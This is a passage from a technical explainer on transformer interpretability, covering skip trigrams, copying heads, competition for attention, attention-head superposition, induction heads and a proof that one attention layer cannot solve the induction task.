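Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so its copying score is 1, the maximum. But attending to "red" makes "red" less likely and "blue" more likely. This is possible because the two eigenvectors, (3, −2) and (1, −1), point in nearly the same direction rather than at right angles. The vector for "red", (1, 0), is the first eigenvector minus twice the second. The matrix leaves the first unchanged and doubles the second, so it maps "red" to (3, −2) − 4 × (1, −1) = (−1, 2), the top row of the table.

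The test does guarantee copying on average. If the eigenvalues are positive, tokens must raise their own logits on average, even if some don't. This is because the eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, and the diagonal of an OV matrix contains each token's effect on its own logit. Here the diagonal entries are −1 and 4, which add up to 3, as do the eigenvalues.

Elhage and colleagues also tried more direct measures, looking at the diagonal entries, which were mostly positive, and at how often a token raised its own logit more than any other token's. These measures also pointed to copying, but they did not consider any of them a fully reliable definition. Part of the difficulty is that copying has no sharp boundary. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copied some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, rather than a particular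 token. This information helps a model choose the right pronoun or verb form.

The test also leaves out the QK circuit, so it can't show what determines which tokens a head copies. *An induction head in disguise* examines a small character-level model with six layers and 24 heads, trained on Nietzsche's writings. One head had a copying score of 0.615, and the next highest score was 0.35. The top head's attention patterns showed that it was an induction head. This ambiguity doesn't arise in a model with one attention layer, because the usual kind of induction head needs an earlier layer. In a one-layer model, a copying head that attends according to its tokens is applying skip trigrams.

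### Phrases, code and facts

The other skip trigrams are harder to summarize. The table below gives some that Elhage and colleagues describe or that Schoeninger lists from their paper, along with two more cases of copying.

| Source token | Current token | Output token | Where the pattern comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| back | and | forth | English phrase |
| past | and | present | English phrase |
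| Israel | K | nes | the Knesset, Israel's parliament |
| new line with two tabs | new line with one tab | else, elif, except | Python code |
| open | comma | r, w, rb, wb | Python code that opens a file |
| `tbody` | `<` | `td` | HTML table |
| lambda | dollar sign and backslash | lambda | LaTeX formula |
| `nbsp` | `>&` | `nbsp` | HTML code for a non-breaking space |

Many of these patterns exist only because of how the tokenizer divides text. Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong together. The tokenizer merges a line break and the tabs after it into one token, so that single token encodes how deeply the new line is indented. A line with one tab after a line with two tabs means that an inner block of code has ended, and a programmer may write "else" or "except" there. The model can therefore predict some of a program's structure from two whitespace tokens, without representing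 the program as a whole.

The pattern is still less precise than the rule, because the two-tab line may be far above, in a different part of the program.

LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics, is a similar case. Its command for the Greek letter λ is `\lambda`. The tokenizer doesn't merge a backslash with the word after it, so in LaTeX a token that ends in a backslash is a strong sign that a command comes next. A copying head can then predict a command that appeared earlier in the document.

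The skip trigram *Israel … K → nes* looks like noise to anyone who doesn't know that Israel's parliament is called the Knesset. The token "K" could begin many words, but an earlier "Israel" makes "Knesset" much more likely. The model predicts the remaining "set" separately. Elhage and colleagues suggest typing a puzzling skip trigram into a search engine and looking at the autocompletions. This works because the search engine's suggestions and the model's weights both reflect what people often write, but the reader has to find the explanation outside the model.

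### Heads that attend by position

A few heads in the one-layer models attend to tokens mainly based on how far back they are. Elhage and colleagues show one that attends to either the current token or the previous one.

The models had no built-in measure of distance, so a head had to construct one from the position vectors that enter its queries and keys. Suppose that two entries of the vector for position i are cos(ωi) and sin(ωi), where ω is a fixed frequency. The dot product of the vectors for positions i and j is then

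cos(ωi) cos(ωj) + sin(ωi) sin(ωj) = cos(ω(i − j))

The product cos(ω(i − j)) is largest when i and j are the same, so a head that used it would attend to the current token. But the QK circuit can rotate one of the vectors before taking the product. If it rotates by the angle ω, the product becomes cos(ω(i − j − 1)), which is largest when j is the position just before i. Other rotations select other distances. A single cosine repeats at regular distances, but a sum over many frequencies can have one clear peak.

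A head that always attends to the previous token predicts each token from the one two places before it, as Rosenfeld's experiment did with words. It doesn't store skip trigrams in the strict sense, because its attention doesn't depend on the current token, so its contribution depends only on the source token and the output. A head that attends to the current token just adds to the direct path's table of adjacent pairs.

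*TinyStories* (2023) reports the same division in a one-layer model with 16 heads, trained on simple children's stories. Several heads attended at different fixed distances. Others attended according to meaning, and in one of these most words attended to the characters' names, "Tom" and "Lucy". The paper suggests that the short-range heads produce words like "the" and "and", whose placement depends mostly on neighboring words. These observations come from attention patterns on one short passage, so they show that a second group of researchers found positional heads, but they don't show how much such heads matter.

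### From weights to behaviour

A large entry in a table shows what a head can do if it attends to a certain token, but the head may rarely attend to that token. For example, when the Nietzsche model's copying head attends to an opening bracket, its OV circuit raises the logit of a closing bracket. When it attends to a closing bracket, it lowers the logit of an opening one. On a handful of test sentences, however, the head attended to the most recent bracket whether or not it still needed closing, so reading only the OV matrix could give the false impression that the head had learned to close brackets. The author concluded that the model had learned half of the mechanism and couldn't use it properly.

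Small entries can also be misleading. Elhage and colleagues note that a head may have a weight of zero for a pattern because another head already attends to the same token and has the same effect. So the absence of *back … and → forth* from one head's table doesn't mean the model lacks that skip trigram.

Running the model on real text would help with both problems, since it would show how often each pattern applies and how much it changes the predictions. It might also help separate useful patterns from bugs automatically, as one of Elhage's co-authors suggests in a comment on *One-layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams*. The published lists give only the strength of each entry, so they can't show what share of a model's good predictions comes from copying, phrases or facts.

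The best independent check on the method comes from Pearce and colleagues, whose one-layer model had eight heads and a vocabulary of only 4,096 tokens. Besides the head that predicts an opening quotation mark after a verb of speaking and a comma, they found several heads that help to close the quotation. In the most notable of these, the source token is an earlier quotation mark and the current token is a punctuation mark. Quotation marks in the stories only open or close speech, so these patterns are clearly useful. Their result shows that searching the weights also finds sensible skip trigrams in a model with a feed-forward layer, although they chose a type of layer that makes this search easy.

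It doesn't test the finding that 10 of 12 heads copy, which comes from a model with no feed-forward layer. A deeper model may also spread a pattern across several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues broke down the attention layers of an 18-layer model into simpler parts and got clearly worse results when each part had to use a single head.

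## Competition for attention and patterns shared between heads

A head's attention weights add up to one, so more attention to one token means less for the others. The amount a skip trigram adds to a logit therefore depends on what else is in the text, although a list of skip trigrams suggests that each amount is independent.

Let sⱼ be the attention score of the token at position j, and oⱼ its OV entry for the output token C. Then

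amount that the head adds to the logit of C = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) oⱼ / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The numerator has one term per token, like a list of skip trigrams, but the denominator includes the scores of all tokens, even those that have no effect of their own on C.

In the invented text "keep it in", "keep" had a score of 4 and got 85% of the attention, which added 2.56 to the logit of "mind". Suppose "hold" also appears earlier in the text, with a score of 6 and an OV entry of 0 for "mind". The attention on "keep" drops to 12%, and the head adds only 0.35. The probability of "mind" then rises from 1% to 1.4%, instead of almost 12%. A list of the skip trigrams that affect "mind" would leave out "hold" because its OV entry is 0.

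Long texts weaken the pattern too. A thousand extra tokens with a score of 0 would cut the attention on "keep" to about 5%, even though none of them is related to "keep" or "mind".

Elhage and colleagues mention in a footnote that the attention weights depend on all the source tokens, but they don't discuss the consequences.

### Four strings that skip trigrams can't handle

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, showed on LessWrong that this competition lets one attention layer do things that no set of skip trigrams can. The example is a tiny language with only four strings:

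- ACQT
- ADQF
- BCQF
- BDQT

The task is to predict the last letter from the first three. The current token is always Q, so the direct path doesn't help. Knowing only one earlier letter doesn't help either, because A, B, C and D each appear in one string that ends in T and another that ends in F.

Knowing both earlier letters settles the answer, but skip trigrams can only add up what each letter contributes separately. Let a, b, c and d be the amounts by which A, B, C and D favor T over F when the current token is Q, and let k be a constant from the direct path. The four strings require:

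- ACQT: k + a + c > 0
- ADQF: k + a + d < 0
- BCQF: k + b + c < 0
- BDQT: k + b + d > 0

Adding the conditions for ACQT and BDQT gives 2k + a + b + c + d > 0. Adding the other two gives 2k + a + b + c + d < 0. They can't both be true, so no choice of numbers works. The model with the lowest average loss would give T and F a probability of 50% each in every case.

A one-layer transformer with two heads solves the task. When the current token is Q, the heads behave as follows:

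| Token | Head 1: attention score | Head 1: effect if attended | Head 2: attention score | Head 2: effect if attended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | very low | none | very high | none |
| B | very high | none | very low | none |
| C | 0 | raises T | 0 | raises F |
| D | 0 | raises F | 0 | raises T |
| Q | very low | none | very low | none |

When B is present, head 1 attends to it and adds nothing to the output. When the string starts with A instead, head 1 puts almost all of its attention on C or D and raises the score of the right answer. Head 2 does the same with A and B swapped.

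| String | Head 1 | Head 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACQ | attends to C, raises T | attends to A, adds nothing | T |
| ADQ | attends to D, raises F | attends to A, adds nothing | F |
| BCQ | attends to B, adds nothing | attends to C, raises F | F |
| BDQ | attends to B, adds nothing | attends to D, raises T | T |

A list of this model's skip trigrams would be badly misleading. It would include *C … Q → T* from head 1 and *C … Q → F* from head 2, with equal strength, so the two would seem to cancel. It would leave out A and B, the letters that decide which head applies, because they have no direct effect on any output.

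A longer pattern with two source tokens could solve this task. But Shlegeris argues that for any fixed pattern length, given enough heads and a large enough vocabulary, someone could construct a similar task that patterns of that length can't solve, because the softmax combines all the scores at once.

Shlegeris imagines that a language model could use the same trick in a head that suggests related nouns in news articles. Those suggestions would be harmful in Python code, so the head might attend strongly to Python keywords and add nothing when it does. Its skip trigrams for nouns would still be in the weights, but they would have almost no effect in a Python file.

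Shlegeris thought training could easily find the two-head solution, but that doesn't establish how much trained models use it. Participants in a research program had also tested how well bigrams and skip trigrams describe a one-layer language model. Shlegeris described the fit as fair but not excellent, without giving figures.

### Replies from Olah and Nanda

Chris Olah, one of Elhage's co-authors, agreed with the example and described it as competition between skip trigrams. Olah compared them to proteins, which bind to some molecules more readily than to others. A protein with a high binding affinity can block another from binding. Predictions have to account for this blocking, but the affinities are still correct and the natural things to measure. Olah had known that skip trigrams compete for attention, but had not realized that this could produce behavior like the four-string example.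 Elhage and colleagues had called the heads independent of each other, but had not meant that the skip trigrams within a head were independent.

This reply keeps the QK and OV tables but drops the idea of adding their entries one by one. That seems right for the four strings, since the two tables contain everything needed to work out the model's answer. But it makes a skip trigram a weaker kind of fact, because *keep … in → mind* then describes only what happens when nothing else in the text gets more of the head's attention.

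Neel Nanda, another co-author, thought it clear that one-layer models do more than apply skip trigrams, and listed some likely examples. One is that a head could lower the attention score as the distance between tokens grows, since "keep" is better evidence for "mind" if it appeared in the same sentence than three pages ago. The attention then has to go somewhere else, and Nanda suggests the token that marks the start of the text. If this token has a fairly high score and little effect on the output, the head can attend to it whenever no skip trigram applies.

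Researchers call a token with this role an attention sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax models need one for certain tasks in which they should respond only to a trigger. This is because a head can't give every token a weight of zero, so to do nothing it must attend to a harmless token.

The start token's score also determines what happens when a source token occurs more than once. Suppose the start token has a score of s, each of n copies of A has a score of a, and all other scores are negligible. The total attention on A is

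n exp(a) / (n exp(a) + exp(s))

Nanda gives two cases. If a is 10 and s is 0, one copy of A gets more than 99.99% of the attention, so further copies make almost no difference. If a is 0 and s is 5, one copy gets 0.7%, two get 1.3% and ten get 6.3%, so attention grows roughly in proportion to the number of copies. The notation A…B→C doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Nanda's other suggestions are:

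- **Priorities.** One skip trigram can switch off another, as in the four strings.
- **Detecting the type of text.** Words such as "return" and "yield" are much more common in code than in novels. A head could attend to them from any current token and raise the logits of all the tokens that are common in code.
- **Using the previous token.** If the tokenizer splits "can't" and "don't" into "can" or "don" followed by "'t", the current token is the same in both cases. A head that always attends one place back can tell them apart.

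Nanda offered these as guesses, and wasn't sure how much the failure of the skip-trigram description matters in practice.

### Can anyone read a model from its weights alone?

Elhage and colleagues had written that all the parameters in a one-layer model were now understandable in context. To Shlegeris, understanding a parameter means knowing what it is for without having to look at the other parameters or the training data. That isn't possible in the four-string model, where the score of 0 for C in head 1 makes sense only alongside the scores for A and B, and only because every string starts with A or B. Shlegeris therefore doubts any plan to understand models without reference to the text they process.

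Olah replied that data is obviously useful, just as watching a program run helps in working out what it does. But Olah's main concern is whether a model will be safe on inputs unlike those it was studied on, and an explanation tied to one set of texts may fail there. Olah had seen this happen in Anthropic's early days, when studying how language models do arithmetic by running them only on arithmetic expressions. Partial explanations soon emerged, but they failed on ordinary training text, where the components that seemed to do arithmetic were often mainly doing something else.

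The four-string model can illustrate both Olah's point and Shlegeris's. Someone who saw only those strings might say that the model checks whether the first two letters match in a certain way. That description doesn't cover ABCQ, which never occurs, but the tables do. On ABCQ, head 1 attends to B, head 2 attends to A, neither adds anything, and the model gives T and F equal probability.

The weights are enough to calculate the answer for any given text, but which entries matter also depends on which tokens tend to appear together. Olah suggests combining the full table of affinities with a list of tokens that are likely to be present at the same time, then working out which entries block which. Nobody has published such an account for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

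### A one-layer model that picks the right name

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, tested a one-layer model on a simplified language task. The original task is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Adhikari reduced these sentences to names and two markers. Each sequence has a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, and a marker where the model has to predict the other name. "John Mary John" should lead to "Mary", and "John Mary Mary" to "John".

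Six names gave 60 possible sequences, and Adhikari trained the models on all of them. The models had no feed-forward layers or normalisation. With one head, the model attended about equally to the two names in the sequence and copied both, giving each a probability of about 50%. With two heads, it got every sequence right.

The two heads had different jobs. One attended to the opening pair of names and raised both of them. The other attended to the repeated name and to whichever of the opening names was different from it, and its output was close to the correct name minus the incorrect one. If the answer is "Mary", the sum is

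(Mary + John) + (Mary − John) = 2 × Mary

The actual division was less clear-cut, since the head that contrasted the names also raised both somewhat. When Adhikari replaced all the name embeddings with their average, the head that raised both names kept much the same attention pattern, so its attention to them depended mostly on position. A two-head model trained without positional information got only about 70% of the sequences right.

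Adhikari takes it as known that a skip-gram model can't do this task and, citing Shlegeris, concludes that a one-layer attention-only transformer has greater capacity. Whether the task supports this depends on what counts as a skip trigram. In the strict sense, the source token can be anywhere, so only the number of times each name occurs can matter. Suppose each occurrence of a name adds s to its own logit and c to the logit of every other name. The totals are:

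| Name | Total added to its logit |
|---|---|
| correct name, which occurs once | s + 2c |
| repeated name, which occurs twice | 2s + c |
| any name that doesn't occur | 3c |

The correct name beats the absent ones only if s is greater than c, and beats the repeated one only if c is greater than s. No skip trigrams of this kind can get every sequence right. (Using different numbers for different names doesn't help, because averaging over the names leads back to the same two conditions.)

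However, simple addition works if the patterns can also depend on position. For example, a name in either of the first two places could add 2 to its own logit, and a name in the third place could subtract 1 from its own. The correct name then gets 2, the repeated name gets 1 and the others get 0. Scaling these numbers up would make the prediction as confident as desired. Two heads with fixed attention patterns could do this without any competition between tokens.

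The four strings are therefore stronger evidence than Adhikari's model about what one layer can do. Their letters always occupy the same places, so adding positions to the skip trigrams doesn't remove the contradiction. Adhikari's model is more useful as an example of two heads whose outputs can be understood only together. The head that raises the scores of both names looks like a simple copying head, but alone it would get half the answers wrong.

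### Toy models of attention head superposition

In many neural networks, a single neuron helps represent several unrelated features, and each feature is spread over several neurons. Researchers call this superposition, and it allows a network to represent more features than it has neurons. Attention heads might similarly implement more patterns than there are heads, with each pattern shared between several heads.

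In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan looked for this in small one-layer transformers. They trained the models on random tokens in which certain skip trigrams occurred more often than chance. These shared a source token but had different current and output tokens, like *keep … in → mind* and *keep … at → bay*. They called such sets "OV-incoherent" because a single head can't store them without errors. When there were more of these skip trigrams than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads. The researchers warned that studying one head by itself could be misleading.

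Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) reported a simpler explanation. Two heads are enough for a large number of these skip trigrams, with no errors at all. With "keep" as the shared source token, the method works like this:

- Head 1 always attends to the current token. From "in" it raises "mind", and from "at" it raises "bay", whether or not "keep" is present.
- Head 2 attends to "keep" if it is present, and then adds nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and cancels head 1.

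With invented numbers, the change in the logit of "mind" after "in" is:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keep" is in the text | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| "keep" is not in the text | +5 | −5 | 0 |

"Bay" gets nothing after "in" in either case, so the unwanted combinations disappear. Earlier, five phrases with "keep" seemed to need five heads for an exact table. This method avoids that limit because "keep" has no output and only draws attention away from the current token. The OV circuit can distinguish "in" from "at" because it receives those tokens when "keep" is absent.

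A list of skip trigrams would fail here too. It would omit *keep … in → mind*, which the model applies perfectly, because the OV entries for "keep" are all zero. Trained models didn't separate the two jobs this neatly; each head took over a share of the skip trigrams. Even so, the July update expressed new uncertainty about whether "attention head superposition" was the right name for the May result.

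Lauren Greenspan and Keith Wynroe then built a toy model called OV-coherent. Its current token is always the same, so the earlier difficulty can't arise. The text contains two signal tokens, each a number from 1 to 4, and ends with 0. Every unordered pair of signals, including doubles such as 3 and 3, has its own correct output. A model with two heads learned the task perfectly.

One head attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The other used the reverse order: 1, 4, 3, 2. When two of these signals were present, the heads therefore covered both. For example, if the text contained 3 and 4, the first head attended to 3 and the second to 4.

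Each head also ruled out pairs by elimination. A head that prefers 2 but attends to 3 can do so only if there is no 2, so it doesn't need to raise the output for the pair 2 and 3. For a text with 3 and 4, the heads raise these outputs:

| Head | Attends to | Raises the outputs for |
|---|---|---|
| prefers 2, 3, 4, 1 | 3 | 3 and 3, 3 and 4, 3 and 1 |
| prefers 1, 4, 3, 2 | 4 | 4 and 4, 4 and 3, 4 and 2 |

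Only the pair 3 and 4 is on both lists, so it gets the highest logit. The same method gives a unique answer for all ten pairs. Greenspan and Wynroe saw this as computation in superposition, because a head's output reflects tokens it isn't attending to.

But the task doesn't require it. Suppose each signal token adds 1 to the output for every mixed pair that contains it, and 1.5 to the output for its own double. For 3 and 4, the correct pair gets 2 and each double gets 1.5. For 3 and 3, the double gets 3 and each mixed pair containing 3 gets 2. One head that attends equally to both signals can therefore choose the right answer every time using ordinary skip trigrams. Greenspan and Wynroe were surprised to find that a single head could solve the task if it had at least four dimensions, which is enough to keep the four signal tokens separate.

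A commenter on their post raised a more general objection. In Anthropic's May example, the model had divided the task into two sensible parts that the researchers hadn't thought of. They had counted skip trigrams, found more of them than heads, and concluded that the model must be fitting several patterns into each head. The commenter suspected that the mistake was continuing to treat a one-layer model as a set of skip trigrams. If researchers describe a model in units it doesn't use, almost any solution will look as if it is spread over several heads.

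The objection is weaker against the toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), because the researchers chose the true units themselves. They created five artificial heads with random OV weights and trained a model to reproduce their combined effect using only two heads. The model received the five attention patterns and learned to mix them. When the OV weights were mostly zeros, it packed the five patterns into the two heads in a regular geometric arrangement, similar to what earlier work had found for neurons. When most of the weights were nonzero, there was little sign of this.

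That shows what superposition between heads could look like and when it might be worthwhile, but not that real heads use it. The model received its attention patterns ready-made and could only add them together, so it couldn't use competition between tokens, which the July solution relied on.

### Shared patterns in real language models

An experiment by Jermyn and colleagues provides some evidence that real models share patterns between heads. They broke down an attention layer of an 18-layer model into 100,000 features. Each feature picks up some information at one position, moves it using a weighted mix of the layer's own attention patterns, and writes it at another position. When they restricted each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. The restricted features also attended more often between tokens that seemed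 unrelated.

They called this a moderate update towards superposition, which seems fair. A feature that can mix several heads has more freedom, so it should fit at least a little better in any case. Mixing can also subtract one head's attention from another's, so some of the improvement may come from isolating one job of a head that does several, rather than from single jobs that several heads share.

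Jermyn and colleagues also found signs that patterns are spread across layers. Decomposing two layers together required about half as many active features as decomposing each separately.

They found that feature clusters varied smoothly in size, with no gap between small and large. They had expected many small clusters for skip trigrams and a few large ones for copying, because copying an arbitrary token needs many dimensions of the OV circuit. A skip trigram needs only one, since it moves a single piece of information, for instance that "keep" occurred. In this larger model, skip trigrams may be one end of a continuum that includes patterns moving two, five or fifty dimensions at a time, and they don't seem to be a separate class of behavior.

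Other decompositions of attention layers also produce units that span several heads. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained replacements for the attention layers of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-160M, they replaced the 12 heads in each layer with about 6,000 simpler ones, of which only 64 are active at a time. About 25% of the units were spread over several of the original heads. One unit that predicts repetitions of "you" drew almost equally on two heads in the same layer. However, each of those heads also completes repeated patterns by itself, so they may be two similar heads sharing the work rather than producing a pattern that exists only in their combination. The new heads also aren't fully independent, because they share QK circuits in groups of 64.

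*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into rank-one pieces, instead of training a replacement for them. The method looks for pieces such that only a few matter for any given text, and removing any combination of the others, even one chosen by an adversary, leaves the output nearly unchanged. The pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. Even attending to the previous token, one of the simplest things a head can do, was spread over several heads in this model.

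Even so, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) say in *HeadVis*, the most recent work from Anthropic, that they suspect some patterns are spread over several heads but have no confirmed example in a real language model. They want to see a behavior that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear when several are viewed together. An average over thousands of features, or a unit split between two heads that each make sense alone, doesn't meet that standard.

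They did find a clear case of the opposite, one head with several functions. In Claude Haiku 3.5, an early head that helps track line width attends from each line break to a previous one. It also attends from the end of a split word to its beginning, for instance from "ability" to "interpret", and from the last three digits of a year to the "1" before them. The head's internal activations formed a separate cluster for each function. The year pattern was strong only from 1000 to 1986, although the tokenizer splits later years in the same way.

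Luger and colleagues point out that a head can do several jobs without superposition. A neuron writes in only one direction, so if it has two meanings, other neurons are needed to determine which one applies. A head can write in many directions, so later parts of the model can distinguish its jobs without help from other heads. One-layer models are an extreme case, since each head holds a huge number of unrelated skip trigrams.

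Researchers have studied competition between tokens much less than superposition in these larger models. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed a way to split the attention score between two positions into contributions from pairs of features. They note that this doesn't directly explain the attention weight, which also depends on the scores at all the other positions. Their method calculates those scores too, but someone has to look through them by hand to find the ones that matter.

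Luger and colleagues' method has the same limitation, because it examines one pair of positions at a time. A head can follow the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score, and Luger and colleagues would like to know how often heads do this. Both the four-string model and the two-head solution for "keep" depend on a rule of this kind.

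## How induction heads differ from skip trigrams

Unlike a skip trigram, an induction head can predict "Dursley" after "Mr" even if the name never occurred in the training data, as long as "Mr Dursley" has already appeared in the text. To do this, the head has to attend to "Dursley" because "Mr" came directly before it. A head in a one-layer model can't do that, because its attention score for an earlier token depends only on that token, the current token and their positions.

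### A circuit of two heads

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in the second layer of a two-layer attention-only model. Each one depends on a head in the first layer. If "Dursley" is a single token, the two heads process "Mr Dursley … Mr" as follows:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and adds information about that token to the residual stream. The position of "Dursley" now holds two pieces of information: its own token, and the fact that "Mr" came before it.
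2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query from the current token, "Mr". It computes its keys from the information that the first head added. The query matches the key at "Dursley", so most of the attention goes there.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "Dursley".

If the current token hasn't occurred before, no key matches. The head then attends mostly to the token that marks the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

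The second step is an example of K-composition, in which a later head computes its keys from an earlier head's output. (In Q-composition and V-composition, it uses that output for its queries or its values.) In the notation of the one-layer equations, the relevant part of the attention score from position i to position j is

tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OVᵖʳᵉᵛ W_E) tⱼ₋₁ / √d

where W_OVᵖʳᵉᵛ belongs to the previous-token head and W_QK to the induction head. Unlike an ordinary QK matrix, the matrix in brackets multiplies tⱼ₋₁ instead of tⱼ, so it compares the current token with the token before the source. For induction, its diagonal entries should be larger than the others, because the diagonal pairs each token with itself.

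Elhage and colleagues checked both this matrix and the OV matrix with the eigenvalue test they had used to detect copying heads. All the induction heads were at the extreme positive end on both measures.

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that an induction circuit can be built from two layers with one attention head each and no feed-forward layers. The first head's attention can depend on token positions alone, and the second's on token content alone.

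A model can also build an induction head through Q-composition. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of such a circuit in GPT-2, which adds position information to the residual stream. An earlier head attends from the second "Mr" to the first and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. The result is the same, so "induction head" describes what a head does rather than a particular set of weights.

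### One text through both mechanisms

Suppose the text is "Mr Dursley saw Potter and Mr", and that a copying head in a one-layer model has learned that both surnames can follow "Mr". With invented scores, this head and an induction head distribute their attention from the last "Mr" like this:

| Token | Token before it | Copying head: score | Copying head: weight | Induction head: score | Induction head: weight |
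|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start of text | none | 2 | 0.061 | 2 | 0.110 |
| Mr | start of text | 0 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.015 |
| Dursley | Mr | 4 | 0.453 | 4 | 0.815 |
| saw | Dursley | 0 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.015 |
| Potter | saw | 4 | 0.453 | 0 | 0.015 |
| and | Potter | 0 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.015 |
| Mr | and | 0 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.015 |

If each head adds 3 to a token's logit when all its attention is on that token, the copying head adds about 1.4 each to "Dursley" and "Potter", because its attention doesn't depend on which name followed "Mr" earlier in the text. The induction head adds 2.4 to "Dursley" and almost nothing to "Potter".

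We can replace the words with unrelated ones: "gravel seven blue tax hum gravel". The copying head is unlikely to have learned a link from "gravel" to "seven", so we assume its scores for all these words are 0. It gives 55% of its attention to the start token and divides the rest equally among the other six positions, so it boosts "seven" no more than "blue" or "tax". The induction head's scores depend only on whether the token before each position matches the current token, so "seven" gets 81.5% of its attention, the same as "Dursley" did.

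Elhage and colleagues ran this kind of test on their trained two-layer model. They drew a sequence of tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary and repeated it three times. There are about 2.5 billion possible pairs of tokens, so most adjacent pairs in such a sequence would be rare or absent in the training data. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in an earlier copy. To show this, the researchers multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector, so that attention to tokens with little effect, such as the start token, hardly counted.

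They considered this strong evidence for their explanation, and it does show that the behavior doesn't come from a table of learned pairs. Olsson and colleagues later made the test part of their definition of an induction head, choosing random sequences to exclude simple copying heads. On repeated random tokens, the head must attend to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current or recent tokens (prefix matching), and must raise the logits of the tokens it attends to (copying).

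### What each mechanism generalizes

In skip-trigram notation, induction is B…A→B, the form of a copying skip trigram, with B as both source and output. It generalizes copying skip trigrams because it works for any A and B, not just for pairs the model learned to link during training.

But an induction head differs from a complete set of copying skip trigrams because it also requires A to have come directly before B. This requirement makes it useful. A head that only stored B…A→B with equal strength for all 2.5 billion pairs would attend to all earlier tokens equally and copy them all, as the copying head did with "gravel seven blue tax hum gravel".

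This requirement makes induction narrower than a skip trigram in one respect. If the text has mentioned "Vernon Dursley" but never "Mr Dursley", the skip trigram *Dursley … Mr → Dursley* still applies, but a strict induction head has no effect because there is no earlier "Mr" to match.

Skip trigrams can also predict tokens that the text doesn't contain. *Keep … in → mind* works in a text where "mind" has never appeared, but an induction head that copies tokens literally can't produce "mind" there. The mechanisms compare as follows:

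| | *keep … in → mind* | *Dursley … Mr → Dursley* | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must training have linked these particular tokens? | yes | yes | no |
| Must the output token have appeared in the text? | no | yes | yes |
| Must the current token have appeared before? | no | no | yes |
| Can the gap before the current token be any length? | yes | yes | yes |

As the last row shows, both skip trigrams and induction can use a token from the previous sentence or from a thousand tokens ago, so induction doesn't differ by having a longer reach. Induction is stricter about distance in one place, since "Dursley" must directly follow the first "Mr".

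Induction heads and skip trigrams can be hard to tell apart from predictions alone. To explain why induction heads are helpful, Riechers and colleagues trained small models on artificial texts, each of which used the same name after every "Mr.", either "Dursley" or "Wonka". Once a name had appeared, the trained models predicted it confidently. But with only two names, a model could do equally well by storing the skip trigrams *Dursley … Mr. → Dursley* and *Wonka … Mr. → Wonka*. A test with names that never appeared in training would distinguish induction from stored skip trigrams.

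The two mechanisms also make different mistakes. A skip trigram can apply where its tokens are unrelated, and induction fails when a repeated token is followed by something new. In the opening of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". Olsson and colleagues found that a model became worse at predicting "Potter" there as its induction heads formed during training, because it now predicted "Dursley" again.

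### Why one layer is not enough

One-layer models can complete *Ralph … R → alph* because a single source token contains both pieces of the name. In ordinary induction, the token to match and the token to copy are at different positions, and a one-layer model has no earlier layer to move information between them.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a limit on what one layer can do. In their version of the task, the model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. Let h be the number of heads, m the width of the model's vectors, p the number of bits of precision in its calculations, and n the length of the text. They show that a one-layer transformer can solve the task only if

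h × m × p ≥ c × n

for some positive constant c. The size of the model therefore has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the text, even with a vocabulary of just three symbols. A two-layer transformer can solve the task with a fixed number of heads and a fixed width, as long as the vocabulary has no more than n symbols. Only its precision has to grow, in proportion to the logarithm of n.

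The proof uses a communication problem in which Alice has a list of k bits and Bob wants to know the bit at one particular position. Bob can't send Alice anything, so she doesn't know which bit he wants and has to send at least k bits to be sure he can work it out.

Sanford and colleagues turn this into an induction task by putting a marker before each of Alice's bits. The marker is "?" before the bit that Bob wants and 0 before all the others, and the text ends with another "?". For example, if Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the third, the text is

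0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?

The correct output is 1, the bit after the first "?". A one-layer transformer that solves the induction task would therefore also find Bob's bit.

Alice and Bob could split the transformer's calculation. At the last position, each head computes a weighted average of value vectors over the text. In one layer, each position's contribution depends only on its own token and place, so Alice can add up the contributions of the bits without knowing the markers. For each head, she sends Bob the average value vector for the bits and the logarithm of their total weight. Bob adds the contributions of the markers and completes the calculation. Alice's message contains h × m × p bits, up to a constant factor. It must contain at least k bits, because Bob could not find the answer from a shorter message.

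The theorem holds for any method of encoding positions and any calculation at each position after the attention layer, so adding a feed-forward layer there doesn't help. But it concerns only models that get every possible text right, not models that usually do well on ordinary language.

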